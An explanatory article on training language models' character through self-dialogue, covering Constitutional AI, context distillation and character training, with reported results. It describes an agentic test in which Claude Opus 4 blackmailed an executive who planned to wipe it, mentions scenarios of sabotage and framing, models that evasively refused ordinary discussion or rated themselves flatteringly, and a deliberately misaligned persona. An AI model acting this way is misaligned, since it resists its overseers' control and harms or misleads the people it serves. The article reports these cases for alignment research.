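# Can a model's character be shaped by training it on its own self-dialogue?

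## What a model's character is and what counts as self-dialogue

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Some developers now train them partly on text the models wrote themselves, such as criticisms of their own answers, descriptions of their own personality, and conversations between two copies of a model. These developers hope that this self-dialogue will give a model a stable character, meaning tendencies in manner, values and choices that it shows across many situations without being prompted to.

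A user can change a chatbot's manner for one reply with a prompt. Lambert's example, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, is asking it to write as a burnt-out employee. Character training changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the new manner becomes the default. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, researchers do not know the main trade-offs of character training or exactly how to study it.

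### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, which shows the model the opening of a document (a book, a news article, a forum thread) and adjusts its weights to make the real continuation more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants, as well as on grammar. A model that predicts human writing therefore learns to simulate people, and the character it portrays at a given moment is its persona.

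A model that has only been pre-trained, known as a base model, is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a web page might. But a prompt alone can make it act like an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. In all of them an assistant answered politely, helpfully and accurately, and the model continued in the same way. It also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything. The examples had suggested a certain kind of person, and the model behaved like that person even in ways the examples hadn't shown.

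Post-training, which is all training after pre-training, makes the assistant permanent. Marks and colleagues argue that it refines a persona the model could already portray, a view they call the persona selection model. Describing a model's character doesn't imply that the program has a self. *The persona selection model*, by Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), points out that people discuss Hamlet's psychology without thinking he is real. It is an open question, as Anthropic acknowledges, whether the persona selection model will still describe models with much longer post-training.

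Models can also drift from their default persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the internal activity of three openly available models and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" them to the assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often pulled the models towards other personas, as did conversations that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings. The second finding raises some doubt about steadying a model by having it reflect on itself, though a live chat differs from a training run.

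### How training changes a model

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. It doesn't change the model's weights and works only while it is present. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to reproduce example texts, much as in pre-training but from a small, chosen set. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples. The answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a preference model, a second model trained on many pairs of answers, each with the better one marked, to give the better answer the higher score.

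It also matters who wrote the training text. Text is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. According to *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026), the main weakness of off-policy text is that the model practises continuing someone else's sentences but has to continue its own in use. Self-dialogue mostly avoids this problem at first, but once training changes the weights, previously saved text comes from a slightly earlier version of the model.

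Context distillation trains a prompt's effect into a model's weights. The developer generates text with instructions in the prompt, then trains the model on that text with the instructions removed, so that it learns to behave as instructed without them. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) explains that the teacher, which generates the text, and the student, which is trained on it, begin as the same model and differ only in the prompt they see.

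Take a small example with invented numbers. The instruction is "If you do not know, say so", and the question is what the user's grandmother called her first dog. With the instruction in place, the model admits ignorance 80% of the time. Without it, the figure is 10%, and in the other 90% of cases the model makes up a name. Askell and colleagues, who introduced the method, train the model to shrink this quantity:

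L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the instruction, X the text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities lies from the first. In the example it starts at 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, and reaches zero when the model in training admits ignorance 80% of the time without the instruction. A simpler method is to save the answers, delete the instruction and fine-tune on what remains. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training.

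Fine-tuning on the instruction itself would have a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in a model's prompt, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, but not to predict 64 at the start of a conversation. Their distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many tests, though human raters slightly preferred the prompted version, choosing it in about 53% of comparisons. They also suggested repeating the distillation, which they likened to giving the model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity".

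### Three kinds of self-dialogue

In self-critique, a model judges its own draft against a written principle and then rewrites it. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, named after the constitution, a written statement of the principles or traits a developer wants. The training text may include only the rewritten answer, which can be about a topic like tax law and never mention the model. Such an answer can affect the model's character only as an example of how to respond.

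In self-description, by contrast, the developer asks the model about its own character and trains it on the replies, known as self-reflection data. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that asks the model for a "Wikipedia-style biography" of itself. This training text consists of claims about the model, so it raises the same difficulty as the list of numbers. Training a model to write that it is patient is, on its face, training it to write that sentence, and only experiments can show whether it also makes the model patient.

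The third kind is conversation between two instances of the same model, often with little or no set topic. The transcripts become self-interaction data. They fall somewhere between the other two kinds, since the copies may discuss their values outright or only show their manner while talking about something else. Developers also generate articles and stories about an AI for training. These are related and may describe the model, but they are not addressed to it, and another model may have written them.

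Self-dialogue is different from the hidden reasoning that many current models write before they answer. That reasoning is for completing the task at hand, such as doing a calculation or fixing a bug, and need not involve character. It is also an unreliable record of what led to the answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Kutasov and colleagues keep hidden reasoning separate from the ethical reasoning they train on. The ethical reasoning is the explanation a user can read, and they generated it with hidden reasoning switched off.

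### Four tests of whether training has shaped character

A persona from a prompt, a trained character and a well-rehearsed recitation can look identical in a single chat, and telling them apart takes four tests.

1. The behaviour appears unprompted, with no system prompt or request calling for it. The fourteen conversations of Askell and colleagues fail here by design, because the polite assistant goes when they go.
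2. It reaches situations unlike the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas closely resembling a test of whether an AI would resort to blackmail or sabotage. Misbehaviour on that test fell, but separate audits showed no such improvement. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar fade. Training on "aligned" or "misaligned" documents moved behaviour apart close to the training data, but the gap closed further away, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent neither set made any difference.
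3. It survives pressure to drop it. Maiya and colleagues append instructions to ignore any role-play and answer as one's real self. They also let the original, untrained model give the first answer in a conversation, then check whether the trained one falls back into that style. The drift that Lu and colleagues measured suggests adding long, emotional conversations in which nobody is attacking the model at all.
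4. It persists through later training. Character training is not always the last stage, and a trait that a round of reinforcement learning wipes out is of little use. Kutasov and colleagues report that their gains lasted through such a round. In separate work, OpenAI found that models it had trained by reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits were harder to push towards harmful behaviour, whether by hostile prompts or by further fine-tuning.

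A model that passes one test may fail another. For example, it could keep a sarcastic tone under heavy pressure in chat but lose it when it starts writing code. The second test probably matters most for self-dialogue because of the risk, which Kutasov and colleagues raise about documents describing a constitution, that the model may learn to recite the text perfectly without internalizing it.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

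Asking the model about its character would be much easier, but after training on self-descriptions this test is close to circular. A successful run will produce the intended self-descriptions whatever happens to the rest of the model's behaviour.

Ordinary post-training already shapes part of how a model describes itself. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to 206 openly available models, including 67 that they could test both before and after post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering warmth, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning, scores rose in 62 of the 67, and the average rise was 0.20. They had earlier tested 41 chat models on items about distress. The quarter least willing to claim such feelings scored 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a simulated person, so they could produce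 these claims but withheld them when speaking as the assistant.

Models' self-descriptions mostly don't match their conduct. Earlier studies had relied on human personality tests, which may fit models badly. To rule this out, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits in which chatbots do differ, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, very consistently, and 151 people rated samples of the models' open-ended replies. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Agreement between the human raters and a panel of AI judges was 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that raters could detect. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than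 the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though that figure is uncertain because the study covered only 25 models.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models for predictions instead of ratings, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When models were given a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the target model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better, at 0.35. Large recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no more self-knowledge than small ones. Asking about "you" did reliably make the predictions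 more flattering, as models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than those of a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour could improve their predictions of it, but the training changed the behaviour too, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. Self-description training could plausibly have the same problem.

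A model's self-report can even change without a change in its conduct. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), prompting models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed their tendency to give in to a user's opinion (0.03, indistinguishable from zero). Because the study used prompting rather than training, it is weak evidence about what self-dialogue does to the weights, but it does show how misleading a before-and-after questionnaire could be.

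Some evidence does suggest that models can introspect. Binder and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour does so better than an equally informed outside model. At Anthropic, Lindsey found that Claude models could sometimes detect when an experimenter had inserted a concept directly into their internal activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a control in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported tampering in this control too, so they may have been detecting that something was odd rather than that their internals had been altered. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall results mixed and any such ability "narrow, unreliable, and dependent on the experimental setup", which seems about right. A changed self-description is therefore best counted as a change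 in that one behaviour, and the four tests should be applied to the model's other behaviour.

Singh and colleagues note that people, too, are unreliable at describing themselves and often make up explanations for what they have done. Yet some people spend years on prayer, recitation or scripted talk meant to change who they are. Researchers such as the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann have studied how these practices change which inner voice people take to be their own. The practices are a natural comparison for a model trained on its own words.

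## Self-critique against written principles

The best-known method for training a model on its own words comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used human ratings to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but it often refused to discuss difficult subjects. When someone asked how to get rid of homeless people, it replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond". The raters had rewarded such evasive answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted an assistant that would engage with these questions and explain its objections. They also wanted to replace tens of thousands of human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles.

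### One prompt through the whole method

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it goes along with many harmful requests. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store without getting caught.

1. The model writes a draft. It recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items such as candy, gum and batteries.
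2. The researchers add a request for criticism, which they draw at random from 16 principles. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for criticising the answer and one for rewriting it. The model writes that the draft gives practical advice on committing a crime, and that stealing cheap goods can harm poorer communities and store employees.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It now advises against theft and suggests assistance programmes or food banks for someone who can't afford groceries.
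4. The new answer replaces the draft and the cycle repeats under another random principle, for four rounds in total. In the second round the model called its answer "perfect" and then reworded it slightly anyway. In the third it complained that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already did. In the fourth it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and took it out.
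5. The researchers join the original question to the revised answers, delete everything in between, and fine-tune a model on the result.
6. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to the question. A feedback model reads both alongside a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and gives each a probability of being the better answer.
7. The researchers train a preference model on these comparisons and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

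Suppose that in step 6 one answer is a flat refusal and the other mentions food banks, and the feedback model assigns, say, 80% probability to the second. The preference model learns from that probability rather than from just a label for the better answer. Bai and colleagues found that using the probability worked much better.

The researchers used 182,831 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these to provoke bad behaviour from a model, and a model generated the rest. Revising the answer to each prompt four times produced about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts. Step 6 used 182,831 comparisons about harm, one per prompt and none rated by people, plus 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

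The model fine-tuned in step 5 had only been pre-trained. A different but closely related model had written the training text, so the text was not strictly on-policy.

### What the method achieved and what the critiques added

A preference model trained on human ratings scored each round of revision as less harmful than the last, but also less helpful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Using more principles made no clear difference to these scores, but the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied.

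Crowdworkers then chatted with the finished models and compared them. After step 5 alone, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the one trained on human ratings of harm. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than both and almost never evasive. One version answered the question about homeless people by saying that it is inhumane to see them as something to get rid of, then discussed housing and treatment. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer when both were equally harmless.

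Models given too much reinforcement learning told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts, including one about whether white people are superior.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critiques mattered by having models revise their drafts without them. Small models did worse, but skipping the critiques made no noticeable difference in the largest model, which had 52 billion weights. Its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, as in the third round of the grocery example, yet the revisions improved on the draft. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. In a large model, then, a principle and a second attempt seem to account for nearly all the improvement, at least on this measure of harm.

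### What the model rehearses

Because the critique isn't in the training text, the model isn't trained to criticise itself. The procedure is an indirect form of context distillation, in which the student learns to give the teacher's final answer on the first attempt, though the teacher needed several.

In one version of the second stage, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between two answers. This made its probabilities so lopsided that the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Here too, the model in training never saw the reasoning, only its effect on the score.

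The model does rehearse any reason that stays in the revised answer. The final answer in the grocery example still includes the point that stealing can hurt other people. Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI*, a blog essay about the method, offers a plausible explanation of why this might be enough. A model can write a decent argument against lying and still lie, because its knowledge of ethics has little influence on its behavior. The model uses that knowledge when it revises an answer, and training on the revised answers makes that behavior habitual.

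Deleting the critique can also cause problems. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a replication on the small open model Mistral 7B, describes a case in which the critique and revision were both sensible, but the original question followed by the revised answer still formed a harmful text, because a reply that works as a correction can fail as a first answer.

Bai and colleagues trained only for harmlessness but expected that the method could also change a model's tone or personality. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested something close to this. They wrote one constitution based on consequences, one on duties, one on virtues, and one describing an AI that defers to human authority. For each, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 500 revised answers to harmful prompts, without the critiques, and 500 ordinary helpful answers. The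 resulting models tended to endorse statements that matched their own constitution. Models trained on harmful prompts only about harassment, or only about illegal acts, also became safer on a broad test and in categories filtered out of their training data.

This is decent evidence that revised answers can convey a general outlook. The match with each constitution is weaker evidence than the safety results, because the test measured how models described themselves, using their answers about whether they would say a given statement. The critic was a different and much larger model, with 405 billion weights, so none of these results depended on a model criticising itself.

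Other methods do train on the criticism. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) taught models to critique flawed solutions, mostly to mathematical problems, and these models improved more than models that imitated correct solutions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the critiques, so the models were not learning from self-criticism. In deliberative alignment, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a stronger model reads a safety policy, reasons about it and answers, and the student learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. Discarding the critique is still common. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) had a model list the changes an answer needed, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on only the original prompts and revised answers.

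### Replications on small open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have mostly tried the method on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, an early public version, used Mistral 7B because it followed instructions well and had few built-in safeguards.

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran both stages on Llama 3-8B, using 10,000 revised conversations for the first and 5,000 comparisons for the second. GPT-4o made the comparisons, so only the first stage was self-critique. After training, harmful prompts succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%. The model's average score on a conversation test fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because its second-turn score dropped by one point.

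Its output had also degraded. In some conversations the model repeatedly thanked the user, offered more help and wished them a great day. Zhang traced this to the revised answers in the first stage, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned to repeat emojis and then began repeating whole sentences. Zhang suggests that only larger models may be able to improve themselves. That goes further than the evidence, since Zhang ran no larger model for comparison and a simple filter could have removed the emojis before training.

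A model can also fail at the critique itself. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four small models using prompting alone. They first disabled each model's refusals by removing a single direction from its internal activity, so that any safe answer would have to come from the critique. Then they gave each model 90 harmful prompts. The two models built on Llama produced far fewer harmful answers after revising. Critiques from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the draft as harmful, and some even suggested ways to improve the harmful advice. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

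Disabling refusals had damaged Gemma and Qwen more than the other models, so differences between the model families may partly reflect that damage. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether everyday actions were wrong fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, because it almost always answered "no". It could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test, so it had kept much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it in open-ended criticism, the step the whole method relies on.

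The apparent success of self-critique also depends on the judge. *Statutory AI* (2026) ran four rounds of critique and revision on Mistral 7B, again without training, and had two AI judges assess the revised answers. One judge rated 70.5% of them as successes and the other 57.2%.

### Rewriting advice with the constitution in view

Anthropic has since applied the same idea to a different kind of conversation. In the test that prompted this work, a model runs as an agent inside a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. In other versions, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of the experiments below on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved less often, averaging 22% of runs across the three scenarios.

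The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then made new transcripts by context distillation, trying several sets of extra instructions. The assistant behaved just as well in these transcripts but discussed its values at greater length. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of text brought it down to about 1%.

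The next dataset resembles the test less. The user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a regional power grid asks how much freedom to give automated defences. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what went wrong that time, and suggests letting the system take easily reversed steps alone while people decide on the riskier ones.

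The researchers made this data in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it, for instance by cutting background that a real person wouldn't bother to give.
5. Generate a first answer, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
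6. Show the whole conversation to a new instance of Claude, along with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Step 6 is self-critique as Bai and colleagues describe it, but with one long, considered rewrite instead of four quick ones. Again, only the final answer goes into the training text. Sonnet 4 wrote both the drafts and the rewrites, so it had the same blind spots when editing as when writing.

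| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas close to the test (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more text (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, all six steps (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
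| Advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice without step 6 | 19% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The model trained on the advice matched the best of the earlier runs with one twenty-eighth of the text, and it also did better in a broad audit of its behaviour. This result is stronger than the low score alone suggests, because nothing in the advice resembles an agent deciding whether to blackmail someone.

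The last row shows that the advice data had almost no effect without the final rewrite. This is surprising because the unrewritten answers also gave advice on ethical problems, and Claude wrote them under instructions to follow the constitution. The rewrite therefore added whatever made the data effective.

### Reasons, actions or better data

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their best evidence is the drop from 15% to 3%, since the assistant resisted temptation in every transcript of both sets. They repeated some runs with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of text doesn't explain the drop.

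But the two sets of transcripts differed in more than the presence of reasons, and even the plainer set contained some. In one plainer transcript, the assistant refuses to sabotage a competing system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The best of the extra instructions told the model to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, keep to established rules and let humans make the final decision. Training on the resulting transcripts may have instilled those attitudes in the model, whether or not the assistant explained them. Accounts of the method also differ. The full report describes generating new answers under added instructions, while a shorter summary by Kutasov and colleagues describes rewriting the answers to include deliberation about values. Rewriting would keep more of the original answer fixed and so make a fairer comparison.

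Kim and Kim (2026) ran a cleaner test on a simpler behaviour in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each of 256 refusals of harmful requests into its formula ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and its explanation, and fine-tuned four small models on one part, the other, or both. They then asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these, Llama 3.1 answered properly 48% of the time after training on formulas alone, 71% after explanations alone and 39% after both. Attempts to trick the same model into harmful answers succeeded 25%, 20% and 21% of the time, respectively. For Mistral 7B, the success rates of these attempts were 27%, 15% and 16%. The explanations therefore accounted for the better resistance to tricks, and the formula mainly taught the models to refuse too much. However, models trained on explanations alone complied slightly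 more often with one set of openly harmful requests.

Kim and Kim also compared explanations that named the particular act, such as counterfeiting money, with vaguer ones about "this kind of behavior". Llama 3.1 answered 80% of the harmless questions after the specific explanations and 66% after the vague ones. So it matters how well a reason fits the case, and a careful rewrite would improve that too.

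The rival explanation is that the rewritten answers are simply better training data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) offers some support for it. The study measured how much a single training step on different kinds of refusal would change a model's weights. A fixed refusal and an arbitrary fixed string would both cause large changes, in partly similar directions. A fixed explanation, repeated whatever the request, would cause a medium change. Natural answers written for each request would cause much smaller changes, in a nearly unrelated direction. A template that included a reason still did not train like a natural answer. But the natural answers also differed in length and in how closely they resembled the model's usual writing, and the measurements can't separate these factors.

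Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found more direct evidence against the importance of reasons. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, a commitment to American interests. The three models scored about the same on tests of honesty and misconduct, and remained similar after further training that rewarded them for breaking the rules. However, they used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution, and national interest is an unusual reason to be honest. They also varied the reasons in the constitution, whereas Kutasov and colleagues varied the reasoning in the answers. A model might learn more from working through a hard case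 than from being told why a rule exists.

The near-test runs and the work of Kim and Kim make it likely that reasons in the training text help, provided they fit the case. The 19% figure is weaker support for this claim. Advice on a dilemma consists largely of reasons even before the rewrite, so the rewrite must have changed their quality, their agreement with the constitution or something else about the answer. Kutasov and colleagues list data quality as a separate lesson. Telling these explanations apart would require rewriting the same first answers in two ways, once adding only reasons and once improving everything except the reasons, while keeping the length equal.

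Kutasov and colleagues do not report a comparison run in which another model does the rewriting, and the revisions that worked for Del Pinal and colleagues did not come from the model being trained. The case for training on rewritten answers is fairly good, but nobody has yet shown that a model benefits from doing the rewriting itself.

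## Character training: from ranked answers to conversations with a copy

Constitutional AI began as a way to make an assistant less harmful, and Anthropic later adapted it to shape Claude's personality. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes this extra stage, called character training, which Anthropic first used on Claude 3. Anthropic reasoned that people admire traits such as curiosity and the ability to tell the truth without being unkind, as well as the avoidance of harm. It expected such traits to affect how a model handles new and difficult situations, so it treated character as a safety matter as well as a product feature.

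### Claude ranks its own answers

The researchers started with a list of traits in the first person. One begins, "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then produced the training data:

1. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
2. With the traits in view, it writes several answers to each message.
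3. It ranks these answers by how well they fit the traits.
4. The researchers train a preference model on the rankings.

In an invented example for the honesty trait, Claude might write a message from a user asking whether a poem is ready to publish. One answer praises the poem and another points out two weak lines. If Claude ranks the candid answer higher, and does the same for many similar messages, the preference model learns to score candid answers highly. Anthropic's description ends with the preference model, but the company calls the method a variant of Constitutional AI, so the scores presumably then guide reinforcement learning.

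In character training, Claude wrote the messages and answers and ranked the answers itself, whereas in the original Constitutional AI people wrote many of the prompts and made all the comparisons about helpfulness. Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted by Lambert that "it's like Claude's training in its own character". People still chose the traits and closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

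Choosing the traits meant deciding how Claude should handle opinions. Anthropic considered having Claude adopt each user's views, hold middle-of-the-road views or claim to have none, but rejected all three. Claiming to have none would mislead people, because training gives a model leanings. The researchers settled on broad traits, such as a willingness to disagree with views that seem unethical or mistaken. Other traits concern what Claude is, such as having no body and being unable to develop deep or lasting feelings for people. The only guidance on sentience was that the question is hard and the answer uncertain.

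Part of the data therefore consists of Claude's descriptions of itself. When a message is about Claude, the top-ranked answer describes Claude's character, and the preference model learns which descriptions to favour.

The method also depends on how well the model already judges, so ranking can strengthen a trait that the model recognises but is unlikely to correct one that it misunderstands. In their blackmail experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting transcripts with a preference model that Anthropic was using to train Claude. This worked worse than selecting every transcript in which the assistant behaved well, which had helped only a little. They believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of how an agent should act in such a dilemma.

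### What Anthropic has disclosed since

In late 2025, users got a Claude model to reproduce a long document about its character. Willison (2025) quotes Askell confirming that the document was real and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. Staff had called it the "soul doc".

In January 2026, Anthropic published a finished version as Claude's constitution. It replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of what the company wants from Claude and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. These seem to include the steps from 2024, with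 a long document in place of the short traits.

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that, besides the rewritten advice, they train on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

The 2024 account gives no dataset sizes, no full list of traits and no comparison between Claude with and without character training. It suggests that the training may partly explain why people found Claude 3 more engaging, but gives no measurement of this. The amounts of text that Kutasov and colleagues report come from experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and don't fully describe how a released model is trained. Neither the 2024 account nor the January 2026 announcement mentions training on conversations between two copies of Claude.

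### Constitutions for eleven personas

Open Character Training is the main source for a method that others can inspect, because Maiya and colleagues released its code, data and trained models. They trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) separately on each of 11 personas. These include sarcastic, poetic and loving assistants, and a deliberately misaligned one that hides harm in apparently helpful advice. All three models were already chat assistants, so each new persona had to displace an existing default.

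Each persona has a handwritten constitution of about ten first-person statements describing a character for the model to play. The nonchalant assistant, for example, has a "laid-back and easygoing conversational tone", shrugs off small mistakes, and treats even serious subjects as if "things usually aren't worth excessive worry". The principles in Constitutional AI are instead instructions to a judge, such as to choose the more ethical answer.

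Maiya and colleagues revised the wording after testing early models. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the method, reports in *Opening the black box of character training* that imprinting a character was easy and the hard part was making the data match the intention. Lambert also warns that data meant to enforce a personality can easily go wrong in unexpected ways.

The method also needs user messages that bring out the persona. For each statement, Maiya and colleagues wrote five messages by hand, and the larger model Llama 3.3 70B generated 45 similar ones, giving about 500 per constitution. One message for the nonchalant assistant is "Oops, I sent an embarrassing typo to my boss. Now what?" The researchers mixed these with LIMA, a public collection of varied requests, so that the model would also practise the persona on ordinary questions.

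### Copying the manner of a stronger model

The first stage of training is distillation from another model, GLM 4.5 Air. GLM's system prompt describes a new AI system with "a deep desire" to express its core traits, lists the constitution word for word, and says that the AI doesn't disclose its traits or comment on them. To make sure GLM considers the traits, the researchers write the first sentence of its hidden reasoning, which is about aligning the answer with them. The student model answers the same messages without these instructions.

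Each message now has a chosen answer from GLM and a rejected answer from the student. Nobody judges the pair, because GLM's answer wins by design. Maiya and colleagues train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adjusts the model directly from the pairs, without a separate preference model, by reducing this loss:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ) ]

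The terms are as follows:

- x is the user's message, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected answer.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less probable an answer has become.
- β controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes. Maiya and colleagues set it to 0.1.
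- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs.

At the start both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer 20 times as probable and the rejected answer one-twentieth as probable, the loss falls to 0.44. In an answer of 100 tokens, a small, consistent shift in word choice is enough to produce a factor of 20, because it takes only about 3% more probability per token.

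Because this loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. Maiya and colleagues add a term, with a weight of 0.1, that directly favours a high probability for the chosen answer. They also add a penalty on each token to keep training stable. Each combination of model and persona has about 6 million tokens of data.

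The preferred answers come from another model, GLM, so none of this is self-dialogue. GLM's answers may also differ from the student's in length, accuracy or recurring phrases for reasons unrelated to nonchalance. DPO reinforces any consistent difference, so the student may learn these along with the persona. Using the student's own answers, written with the constitution in context, would separate the persona from GLM's other traits, but a small model may be worse at adopting it.

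### The model writes about itself and talks with a copy

In the second stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the distilled model writes its own training text. It answers ten prompts about itself, 1,000 times each. Four ask for a letter to an old version of itself, a long biography, a diary entry for future versions to recall, and a personal backstory. The other six ask how it should act from day to day, how its values changed during training, what legacy it would like, what its values imply for future AI systems, what its primary drives are, and what its true purpose is. A model has no memory of its own training, so it invents the backstory and the account of how its values changed.

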